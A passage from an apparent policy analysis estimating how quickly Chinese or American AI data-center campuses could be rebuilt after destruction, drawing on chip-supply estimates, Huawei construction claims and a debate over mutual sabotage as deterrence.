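Huawei claims much faster construction. ServerNews' *Huawei представила четырёхуровневый 3D-ЦОД в качестве эталона для ИИ-кластеров* relays a report that a four-storey data center in Wuhu took about nine months to build, compared with the usual 18 to 24. Huawei says it can supply more than 90% of the mechanical and electrical systems preassembled, cutting their delivery time from six months to three. Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure* adds that the company hopes to deliver whole AI data centers in four to six months, but doesn't give their size. Epoch AI estimates that a building at Wuhu takes 550 days to become fully operational, so the nine months probably cover the structure and leave out much of the fit-out and the chips.

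The Chinese government could speed up a rebuild by giving one owner first claim on the country's chips. ServerNews reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China has access to 4.6 million H100e and will have 8.8 million in 2027. Those totals include chips in other countries that Chinese companies rent over the internet. Without them, China would add about 2.4 million H100e. Replacing a data center as large as Colossus 2 would therefore take all the chips due to be added in China over around half a year, plus the time to install them. Other Chinese developers would get almost no new chips in the meantime.

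Much of that supply depends on American decisions, since the institute expects US-designed chips to provide about 65% of China's capacity in 2027. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. With such imports, a state-backed Chinese company might rebuild about as fast as an American one, but it would probably need several years if it had to rely on Huawei's chips alone. Horinger and its sister campus in Wuhu are together projected to have about 290,000 H100e by early 2028, roughly a quarter of what Colossus 2 had in June 2026.

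But China may not have a gigawatt AI campus yet. Losing all of Horinger would remove less than 2% of the computing capacity the institute attributes to China, and the government could probably make up for the loss by moving work to other sites.

### What analysts have argued about rebuilding

Rebuilding times came up in a debate about deterrence. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that rival countries could keep each other from racing to build superintelligent AI by threatening to disable each other's projects. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the threat would be reliable, partly because a country could rebuild its data centers or move training to other facilities.

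In a reply below the article, someone who writes as one of the proposal's authors disagrees, arguing that projects which need huge amounts of computing in one place are easy to see and "credibly vulnerable to severe disruption". Neither side estimates how long rebuilding would take. The measured build times support Wildeford and Delaney's claim that a loss needn't be permanent, but they are also long enough for a rival to close much of the gap. Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States, and all four rebuilding estimates that assume a six-month wait for chips are longer than that.

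Losing a campus would set a country back by that much only if it had no other capacity. Epoch AI finds that most of the world's AI computing capacity probably doesn't go to frontier AI developers. A government willing to take chips from other users could therefore keep its leading project going while the campus was rebuilt. A private company can't do that without its competitors' agreement, so the same loss could set back a company much further than its country.

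Analysts disagree about how far money and political will can shorten construction. Epoch AI suggests that a crash program on the scale of the Manhattan Project could shorten lead times, and that builders can start on permits before they have funding. But it expects lead times to stay long enough to slow the growth of AI computing, and says there is little evidence on how much time extra spending saves. Bye cites an estimate of at least three years for a gas-fired facility with carbon capture, and other estimates of five years or more for large plants. xAI and Williams have since built gas power for data centers in much less time, but in smaller units and without carbon capture.

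The shortest outside estimate is a vague warning of disruptions lasting months, from a report summarised in OECD's *US AI Datacenters Face Chinese Espionage and Sabotage Risks* (2025), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents. That estimate fits the loss of some chips or a single building. It is too optimistic for a whole campus unless the owner has empty buildings, turbines and chips within reach. It could also be too optimistic for a substation if the owner had to wait more than two years for a new transformer.
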